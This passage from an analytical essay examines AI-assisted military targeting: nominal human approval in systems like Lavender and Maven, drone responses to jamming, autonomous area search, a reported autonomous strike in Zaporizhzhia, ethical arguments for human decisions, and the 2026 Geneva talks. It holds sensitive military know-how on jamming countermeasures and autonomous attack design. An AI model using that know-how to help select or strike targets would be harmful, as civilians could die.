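A reviewer can also check one part of a machine's recommendation and accept the rest unexamined. In the accounts of Lavender, the officer checked whether the target was a man. If he accepted everything else without looking at the evidence, the machine in effect decided whether the man was a militant. People still set the score above which someone became a target, chose the bomb and flew the aircraft. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* also stresses that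 officers lowered the criteria for killing people in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept. Lavender was therefore not an autonomous weapon, but it may have selected individual people almost as automatically as one would.

Rules about autonomous weapons may miss this kind of automation. The ICRC's definition excludes software that advises a human, even if the human considers the advice only briefly. In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson found that Maven's developers were handing computers three of the six targeting steps that involved people, and making the human a supervisor at a fourth. A person still made the final decision to strike, but by then most of the work of selecting the target was done.

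An army can test whether its staff are really reviewing targets by watching what happens when the number of proposals rises. If proposals double and the staff approve twice as many per hour without any new help, the length of the queue determines how carefully they look. The army should also check what happens to a target that nobody reviews in time. The system still requires human authorization if the strike is held, but if the strike goes ahead, the arrangement is at best supervised autonomy, whatever the army calls it. Outsiders would need some of the same information, and Manson suggests that militaries would have to disclose how long they spend on each decision and how many sources they use to confirm each target.

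Nominal approval also distorts the comparison between autonomous weapons and AI-assisted humans. If the staff approve everything, civilians face the machine's error rate, and the army can't claim the benefits of human judgment. But the results aren't evidence that human judgment adds nothing, because the staff had no time to exercise it.

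## When jamming cuts the link to the operator

An army with too many targets to review can hire more reviewers or attack fewer targets. But if jamming cuts the radio link, even an operator with one target and plenty of time can't affect the attack. A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the video from her drone, her commands to it, or both, so she may be unable to stop the drone from hitting the utility truck even if she knows exactly why it should be spared.

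The link often fails near the target, because armies place jammers beside whatever they want to protect. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when a drone flies low. The operator tends to lose contact in the last part of the flight, just when she would have the best view of the people around the target.

### Four responses to a lost link

What the drone does next depends on the instructions that people gave it before launch.

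| Response | Human decision that remains | Age of that decision at impact | Main danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | A general rule for lost links | No attack takes place | The drone may crash or explode where people live |
| Return | A general rule for lost links | No attack takes place | An armed drone may fail on the way back |
| Continue to a chosen target | The choice of that target | Seconds, or more than an hour for a distant target | The situation may have changed since the choice |
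| Search an area | The choice of area, target type and time limit | Minutes to hours | Nobody has assessed the object that the drone attacks |

Aborting the attack protects the family in the truck, as long as the drone doesn't come down on the house. But it makes a jammer a complete defense, so many of an army's attacks would fail if it faced many jammers.

Flying home when the link is lost saves the drone, but jammers often also block the satellite navigation it would use to find its way. It can instead compare its camera images with stored images of the terrain. Tomahawk missiles did this in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons. An armed drone that flies home can still endanger its crew or reveal their position to the enemy.

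With terminal guidance, the drone continues to the truck the operator marked on her screen, even if the truck moves. In an area search, it attacks any truck of the type and in the area a commander specified, which makes it fully autonomous.

US policy makes the same distinction. Since 2012, the Pentagon's directive has barred a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact from attacking targets that no operator selected, though it may continue to a target that an operator did select. Designers can combine two of the responses by making the drone continue if the operator has marked a target and abort if she hasn't.

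### Ten seconds or twenty minutes

The more time passes between an operator's choice of target and the strike, the less that choice protects civilians. Suppose the operator marks a truck outside a family's house ten seconds before impact, and then the link fails. The family could still come out in those ten seconds, but they probably won't. If she marks the truck twenty minutes before impact, they have time to pack, get into the truck and drive away.

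The risk depends on how often people come near the target. If civilians arrive at random, on average once every m minutes, the chance that at least one arrives within t minutes of the decision is

1 − e^(−t/m)

If someone comes near the truck once an hour on average, the chance that someone has arrived is 0.3 percent ten seconds after the operator's decision and 28 percent after twenty minutes. At a busy market, where someone arrives every minute, it is 15 percent after ten seconds. For a tank in a field that a civilian passes once a day, it is only 1.4 percent after twenty minutes. A twenty-minute-old decision about the tank may therefore be safer than a ten-second-old decision about a truck at the market. The formula leaves out anyone the operator overlooked when she chose the target.

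The target may also move. A truck driving at 50 kilometers an hour covers about 140 meters in ten seconds and 17 kilometers in twenty minutes. Software can follow it for ten seconds, but a drone that arrives twenty minutes later has to find it again and may pick a similar one. The operator chose a particular truck, but the drone is then, in effect, searching for any truck of that kind. The swarm that arrives after the tanks have scattered has the same problem.

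A building doesn't move, so an old decision to attack a headquarters still applies to the same building, though the people inside may have changed. That decision may even be better than a recent one to attack a truck, if analysts spent days checking the building and the drone operator had only three seconds to look at the truck. A decision's age and its quality are separate problems. The decision to attack the school in Minab was wrong before anyone launched a missile, and a perfect link would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the target again.

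### Hit rates in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have fought over radio links on a far larger scale than in any earlier war. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 small attack drones a month in 2025. Pilots fly most of these through video goggles. One Ukrainian interviewee said a modified commercial drone could fly 15 kilometers out and back "if we are lucky" and nobody jams it.

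In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British defense think tank RUSI estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jakub Jajcay, who flew such drones as a foreign volunteer, wrote later that year that 43 percent of his team's flights hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent if he included missions that the team called off before flying. Jamming, bad weather, broken parts and pilots' mistakes all contribute to these failures, so neither estimate shows how many drones an army loses to jamming alone.

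In the most quoted comparison, CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The newsletter Trench Art claims that AI terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described.

A large improvement is plausible because the software takes over where the radio link tends to fail, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Bondar's figures are estimates, not results from a trial in which the same pilots flew both kinds of drone against similar targets. Units that receive the new equipment first may have better pilots, and the companies that sell it have a reason to publicize its best results. A hit rate also doesn't show whether the pilot chose a lawful target or whether the software switched to another vehicle on the way.

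### How common area search is

*NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, reported in August that the Russian and Ukrainian armies used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing such systems in Zaporizhzhia since May.

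Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that an earlier test killed two Russian soldiers. The company says that two years ago ten drones flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The test was a one-off, and the evidence for it is the company's own account.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on military technology, describes much wider use by Russia. Главком's *Росія почала застосовувати дрони, які самі знаходять цілі* quotes him as saying that dozens of Molniyas, cheap Russian attack drones, attack with this technology every day on the Zaporizhzhia front. He says a drone can follow a road and look for trucks and fuel tankers. In Новини.LIVE's *Флеш*, from late October, he adds that a drone can follow a railway until it finds a train, or recognize a warehouse partly by the trucks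 parked beside it.

It is hard to tell from these claims how many drones choose their own targets. Beskrestnov's "technology" includes navigation by camera as well as target selection, and a drone that finds its own way to a fixed address hasn't necessarily chosen what to attack. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that, around the beginning of July, he had said autonomous target selection was in early combat tests on both sides. Even if 50 drones a day selected their own targets, that would be about 1,500 a month, less than 1 percent of the number of small attack drones that Ukraine alone used in an average month of 2025. Independent target selection has probably moved beyond isolated experiments on one part of the front, but it is still rare in the war as a whole.

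The technical step from terminal guidance to area search is small. AIN argues that existing hardware and software are enough for area search and that Russia has a strong military reason to adopt it. Without satellite links or a network of radio relays, an army can strike distant targets only at coordinates it already knows, unless its drones can find and attack moving targets by themselves.

### Keeping the operator on a cable

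Armies also counter jamming by replacing the radio link with a cable. The drone unwinds a hair-thin optical fiber as it flies, and the fiber carries video and commands. Molloy traces both fiber-optic control and terminal guidance to pressure from Russian and Ukrainian jamming. Radio noise doesn't affect the fiber, so the operator can see a family come out and turn the drone away in the last second.

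At short range, an operator can control a drone through a cable, so jamming does not always force an army to let the machine decide. The operator can make her decision closer to the moment of the strike than she could with terminal guidance, and she can use the same software to help her recognize what she sees.

The cable can snag on trees and buildings or break, and its spool takes up weight that could go to explosives or batteries. The cable's length limits most drones to a few tens of kilometers at best, which rules out strikes deep behind the front. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, so the cable doesn't help an army launch more drones than it has people to fly them.

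A fiber-optic cable also keeps the decision with a human without ensuring that she decides well. A careful operator can use that control to spare people, but one who intends to kill them has the same control. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone crews had deliberately hunted civilians in the Kherson region. The crews could see their victims clearly.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

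On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city more than ten kilometers from the front. The regional administration first reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026). The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old student and two men.

Seven weeks later, The New York Times published an investigation in which Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that software had guided the drone without an operator. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that this was probably the first time Russia had killed people without a human in the loop.

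Humans made most of the important choices. Russia was already attacking gas stations across Ukraine. The Center for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates war crimes, counted 15 such attacks in May and 66 in June, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). Zaporizhzhia's deputy mayor counted 54 in the city in the 24 days up to July 27, as Skai's *Νέος στόχος της Ρωσίας* reports. Operators reportedly directed the July 6 drone to a particular station, and developers had trained its software to recognize propane tanks.

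The software apparently had to find the tanks on arrival and steer the drone into them, but The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there.

Meduza reports several pieces of evidence that the drone was autonomous. Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wreckage contained small Nvidia computers, and experts say unencrypted data on one of them included images of the terrain and code showing which objects to attack. The missing antennas alone would prove little because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone can fly a programmed route without choosing anything.

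The evidence that such a drone killed the three people is weaker than the evidence that such drones exist. The Times' reporters saw and photographed two other drones that had failed to explode, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computer was its product, but the people who read the code and examined the wreckage work for one side in the war. The claim that this drone was looking for propane tanks is an inference from the code and the way the drone flew. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, but according to Rzeczpospolita, she said this would be true only if the findings were confirmed.

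Even if every finding is right, humans picked the gas station and the software chose only an object inside it. That is closer to terminal guidance than to a drone that roams a road looking for trucks, although nobody had marked the tanks on a screen. The people died because someone decided to attack a gas station in a city and because the drone hit a wall. A pilot with a working link might have flown around the building and set off the propane, which could have killed more people. The strike is therefore weak evidence about whether machines judge targets worse than humans do.

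The gas station attack better illustrates the loss of any chance to stop a strike. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone needs at least six minutes to fly in from the front, and the customers at a gas station change constantly in that time. Nobody could call off the attack when people were at the pumps, though nothing about Russia's campaign suggests that an operator would have done so.

This drone's designers left out the link to the operator, which protects it from drone detectors as well as from jamming. After finding an earlier Molniya without a control antenna, Beskrestnov warned that drone detectors no longer save people, since there is no signal to detect. But a drone that transmits nothing could still receive an order to abort. Removing the receiver as well gives up human control even when nobody is jamming.

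### Fewer stray drones, more attacks

A jammed drone with no backup is dangerous because it carries explosives and nobody controls where it falls. This rarely matters to civilians when the drone falls in a field at the front, but in a town, a jammer protecting a barracks can send it into the apartments next door.

Terminal guidance could greatly reduce such accidents. Suppose 15 percent of drones hit their targets without it and 75 percent with it, which are the midpoints of Bondar's ranges. To hit 100 targets, the army would launch about 667 drones without guidance, and 567 would miss. With guidance, it would launch about 133, and 33 would miss. If even a few in every hundred stray drones land on homes, that difference saves many people, and the operator still chooses the target.

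The army might instead launch all 667, hitting 500 targets and missing 167 times. If 4 percent of its chosen targets are wrongful, wrongful strikes rise from 4 to 20. As with faster targeting software, the harm from extra attacks can outweigh the benefit of fewer drones going astray.

Area search creates a different risk, because the software must distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Suppose 1,000 trucks use a road and 50 of them are military. The software correctly identifies 90 percent of the military trucks and misidentifies 5 percent of the civilian trucks as military. It would mark 45 military trucks and about 48 civilian ones, so more than half of its targets would be civilian despite its apparently good accuracy. On a road that most civilians have abandoned, where 950 of 1,000 trucks are military, the same software would mark 855 military trucks and two or three civilian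 ones.

An attacker may not mind the first result. AIN writes that even a 25 percent error rate would not matter militarily, because the drones are cheap and plentiful. The errors would matter a great deal to the people on the road. An operator who watches soldiers load a truck before she marks it can avoid much of this problem, because she has evidence about that truck and isn't relying on its shape.

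Making a drone search for its own targets whenever it loses contact creates another danger. A town that uses jammers to protect its people would cause the drones overhead to start choosing what to attack.

### The autonomy that jamming justifies

Jamming is a strong argument for weapons that can navigate without a link and finish an attack on a target that a human has just chosen. Terminal guidance requires good machine perception, but the machine doesn't have to judge who may lawfully be attacked. The weapon can also break off the attack on its own when people appear near the target.

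The permission to attack should expire. If an army accepts a 1 percent risk that a civilian arrives after the last human look, the formula gives a limit of about 14 minutes for the tank in the field, 36 seconds for the truck beside the house and less than one second at the market. These limits depend on a guess about how often people pass, but a commander has to make that guess anyway when she approves an attack that nobody may be able to stop. If the time runs out before the drone arrives, the drone should abort over open ground.

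A lost link is a much weaker argument for area search. It stops the operator from choosing a target, but it doesn't make the machine able to choose one well. Most targets that armies attack at long range are also fixed, so people can select them before launch. An army doesn't need the machine to choose if it can use a cable, wait for the link to return or approach from outside the jammed area.

The strongest case for area search is a mobile rocket launcher in a heavily jammed area that no cable can reach. Sparrow's dilemma is hard to escape here, because a weapon that needs an operator's approval can't receive it. If civilians have left the area and the launcher looks unlike anything else on the road, a commander could defend sending a drone to find it, with tight limits on area, time and target type. She would need recent evidence that the area is empty of civilians, since she couldn't learn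 from the drone whether any had come back.

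## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

Even if an army could show that, for every kind of target, a machine alone makes fewer wrongful strikes than any human-machine team, some people would still want a human operator to decide whether to strike. They argue that somebody must answer for each killing, that attackers owe the people they attack a human judgment, and that a human can refuse an order or show mercy. Philosophers call these arguments deontological because they rest on what people owe each other and not on how many die.

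Heller rejects reasons that do not depend on accuracy because they would rule out autonomous weapons even if the weapons killed fewer civilians. In his reply to critics, he calls his position "unabashedly consequentialist" and says he would happily join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they could never obey the law better than soldiers. He complains that his critics' position, unlike his, can't be proved wrong. That complaint is fair against a prediction that humans will always fight more humanely than machines. It fails against a claim about duty, because casualty figures can't disprove such claims, including Heller's own principle that casualties are what matter.

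### Who answers for the strike

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a weapon that makes its own choices. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the commander can't predict or control which targets it picks, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

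The usual reply is that the commander who launches the weapon remains responsible. Heller sees the weapon as a tool that attacks the kinds of people and objects humans have set it to attack. On this view, the commander is in much the same position as one who orders an artillery barrage without knowing where each shell will land.

Suppose tests show that a drone makes one wrongful strike in 100, and a commander launches 300 such drones. She should expect about three wrongful strikes but can't know which they will be. She can answer for the launch, including how large an area she allowed and how recently anyone had checked it for civilians, but she can't explain why one drone attacked a particular family's truck. An operator who had examined the truck could give reasons for attacking it, and investigators could compare those reasons with the evidence the operator had.

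The commander's responsibility is clearest when she has set narrow limits. It becomes less clear when the situation changes after the launch, as when the drone swarm arrives to find the tanks scattered. If the swarm then breaks the law while hunting individual tanks, it is uncertain, according to Just Security, whether and how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

Criminal law also makes it difficult to hold someone accountable for an autonomous weapon's targeting mistakes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intends it, and a commander who honestly expects her drone to hit military trucks doesn't intend to attack civilians. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, but a machine can't commit a crime. The commander's state still has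 to pay compensation for violations by its forces. In the title of her reply to Heller, Bo calls accountability gaps for targeting mistakes "inevitable".

Having a human decide doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished for a mistaken strike either. After the strike on the Kunduz hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because its investigators found that the crew had not meant to attack a hospital. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon punished no one. A human decision does give investigators someone to question, which helped them reconstruct both mistakes. A machine's records might help as much or more if they showed why it chose a target, but they often show only what it detected.

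### What attackers owe the people they attack

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow builds on an essay about war by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even an enemy deserves treatment as a person. An attacker must therefore be able to direct the violence at him for a reason that concerns him. A soldier who shoots another because he is a combatant still has a human relationship with him. Sparrow thinks this relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon attacks, because nobody has decided whether this person should live or die.

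An obvious objection is that people have killed at a distance for centuries. An artillery crew doesn't know whom its shells will kill, and a person who lays a mine may be unaware when it explodes. Sparrow could reply that some of these practices are also disrespectful, but he can't condemn all of them without condemning most of modern war. He could also say that the commander expresses the necessary respect when she launches the weapon, but then an autonomous weapon could meet the requirement too.

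In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) respond to two of Heller's examples. The first is the CAPTOR, a naval mine that waits on the seabed and releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. They answer that the weapons that worry critics will look for a much broader range of targets with far more autonomy. The second is reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place where an unseen enemy may be hiding. They answer that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. They deny that this makes humans good, but argue that the law of war developed for flawed human beings, and that a machine that replaces a human role in killing changes the moral character of war even if it doesn't "decide" as a person does.

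Heller replies that they never explain why this understanding would lead to less violence. He also argues that most of the law depends on visible facts. A soldier who privately wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or a white flag, and an army may attack a tank that is carrying wounded soldiers if the attack is proportionate. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. His argument fits uniformed soldiers and tanks better than the truck. But even if he is right about every case, he does not answer Schwarz and Renic's moral objection to leaving the killing to something that can't understand it, however well it follows the rules.

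The argument from respect is harder to accept if the machine really is more accurate. Suppose that requiring human decisions would lead to ten more civilian deaths in a war. Before the war, every civilian would have a reason to prefer the machine, since it lowers her own risk of dying. A defender of the human decision has to say either that avoiding a disrespectful way of killing is worth some of those lives, or that the estimate of extra deaths is never reliable enough to act on. The second answer is more convincing in practice, but it makes the case for human decisions depend on accuracy again.

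The requirement also covers fewer weapons than critics sometimes suggest, because no respect is owed to an incoming missile or an unmanned radar. The argument applies most directly to weapons that target people, including enemy soldiers as well as civilians. A truck is a mixed case, because the weapon recognizes an object but kills whoever is inside.

### Public opinion

Sparrow also offers a more modest version of his argument, in which respect depends partly on convention. People in many societies regard mutilating an enemy's corpse as an insult, although the dead man feels nothing. If people similarly regard death by an autonomous weapon as degrading, that is a reason not to use one.

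This version makes public opinion relevant. Ipsos surveyed adults in 28 countries in late 2020 for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and found that 61 percent opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported them. Two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half said that the weapons would be unaccountable. Many people therefore share the objections based on respect and responsibility. But Ipsos didn't ask whether they would still object if the weapons killed fewer civilians.

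Opposition also depends on the situation. In survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries were developing them, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Both surveys predate the full-scale war in Ukraine, and opinions may have changed since. If the convention is as flexible as Horowitz's results suggest, it is a weak basis for a permanent ban.

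### Refusal and mercy

In March 1968, the U.S. Army helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw American soldiers killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors and had the survivors flown to safety. An autonomous weapon could follow a rule against attacking children, but the people who order a massacre may also control the weapon's rules, and they need fewer accomplices if it has no operators.

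The number of people in the targeting process therefore matters, not just whether one of them approves each strike. If one person in 100 would refuse to take part in an atrocity, a staff of 2,000 would include about 20 who would refuse, but a staff of 20 would probably include none. Software that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 weakens this protection even if a human still approves every target. The protection is only partial, since Russian crews hunted civilians in Kherson.

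Mercy means sparing someone the law allows one to kill, so it differs from refusing an unlawful order. A drone operator might let an exhausted soldier walk away from his trench. Heller argues that such choices have unintended consequences that make war less humane overall, especially since bias and anger accompany compassion. The spared soldier may kill someone the next day, for example, and the operator may spare men who remind her of her brother but not others. These are good reasons not to count every act of mercy as a benefit, but they don't show that mercy does more harm than good overall, which would be very hard to measure.

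Designers could also build restraint into a machine, such as a rule not to attack fleeing soldiers. Such a rule would spare people more consistently than an operator's sympathy does, but it can't cover a reason for mercy that nobody anticipated.

### Asaro's conditions for a valid decision

All of these reasons require a person to do more than press a button. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the person who decides must have enough time to deliberate, adequate information and suitable training, and must be accountable for the result.

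Schwarz and Renic describe operators of systems such as Maven who sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept'". An operator at that pace may be well trained and named on the approval, but she usually lacks both the time and the information to judge whether an army still uses a truck. The table compares her with people in other arrangements.

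| Arrangement | Who can explain the strike | Who judged this target | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator investigates the truck and approves the strike | The operator | The operator | The operator, before she approves |
| An operator approves 80 targets an hour | The operator can explain little beyond the recommendation | Mostly the software | The operator, though she rarely learns of a reason to |
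| A commander sends a drone to search for trucks | The commander can explain the launch but not the choice of truck | No human | The commander, before launch |
| A crew switches a ship's gun to automatic fire | The commander can explain why the gun was on | No human, but the target is usually a missile | The crew, before the gun fires |

The operator who investigates also needs to be allowed to refuse. Asaro's conditions don't include this, but an officer who expects a reprimand for every delayed strike may not dare to refuse, even with the time and information to do so. An army could check whether its operators are free to refuse by looking at what happened to the careers of those who did.

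### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system and the organization behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots responded wrongly. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid too little attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

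The same pattern appeared in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but had not classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly, watching a machine that rarely requires intervention.

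An operator who approves 80 strikes an hour is in a similar position. If one of them hits a school bus, her name is on the approval. Her superiors set the pace and the developers chose what the software would show her, yet it is easier to discipline her than to redesign the system. It is uncertain whether armies would discipline her, since Elish's evidence comes from civilian industries and the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. Whether or not she is punished, the argument from responsibility fails, because the people who could have prevented the mistake don't have to answer for it.

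### Is nominal approval worse than declared autonomy?

An army that openly let the machine choose targets would have to defend that decision. Its commanders could not blame an operator for mistakes, so they would have more reason to study the machine's error rate and limit where it attacks. Nominal human approval can also help an army avoid rules for autonomous weapons. For example, the senior review required by the American directive generally doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, and a weapon that needs only an operator's hurried approval may qualify as one.

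Nominal approval can be better than none for the people under attack. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them wrongful, and the hurried operator stops two of those, so 48 go ahead. But if the commander believes that the operator is a real safeguard and therefore orders 1,500 strikes, wrongful strikes rise to 72 at the same rates. Whether nominal approval helps depends on how much false confidence increases the number of attacks, and no one seems to have measured that.

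An army that openly makes its weapons autonomous and abolishes the operator's post loses a person who might notice something strange on a quiet day and who could later be a witness. It may also be unable to restore proper human review, because nobody will have the training.

Nominal approval is therefore worse for accountability, but not necessarily for civilians. An army can pursue both accountability and civilian protection by keeping the operator's power to stop a strike while testing and restricting the system as if she were not there. The commander who sets the pace of strikes should then answer for those that nobody had time to examine.

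### What American and British rules require

US policy says weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Just Security says the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The standard doesn't require constant control of a weapon, but the people who authorize and operate the weapon must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. A commander could therefore meet the standard by making a careful decision to launch. The standard sets no minimum time or amount of information for judging a particular target.

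The White House memorandum set an early September deadline for updating the directive, but no new version appears to have become public by late November. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy, but that passage doesn't concern strikes. According to AP, it also calls for AI that respects the chain of command. That requirement covers who may give orders and doesn't specify how closely anyone must examine a target.

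American officials describe the human role in different ways. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining what to hit, provided humans were confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended. Bradley's condition is about reliability, so a sufficiently accurate machine could meet it, but its accuracy would not answer any of the deontological arguments for a human decision.

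Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so the policy does not require a human to approve every attack, despite the common claim that it does. The Ministry of Defence's current review could loosen the policy further or state more openly what it already allows. Carns wants the option to remove human supervisors. If the review provides that option, its value for accountability will depend on whether it also names the officer responsible for using the option.

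### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether it should be binding.

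Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the conference start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control or accountability, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

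The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty and pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

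The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. The first prohibition would help ensure that a commander can answer for what she launches, and the second would give legal force to part of the argument from respect. Neither would cover the operator who approves a target every 45 seconds, because the ICRC doesn't count the software she uses as an autonomous weapon.

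Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. The United States and Russia never joined it, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving.
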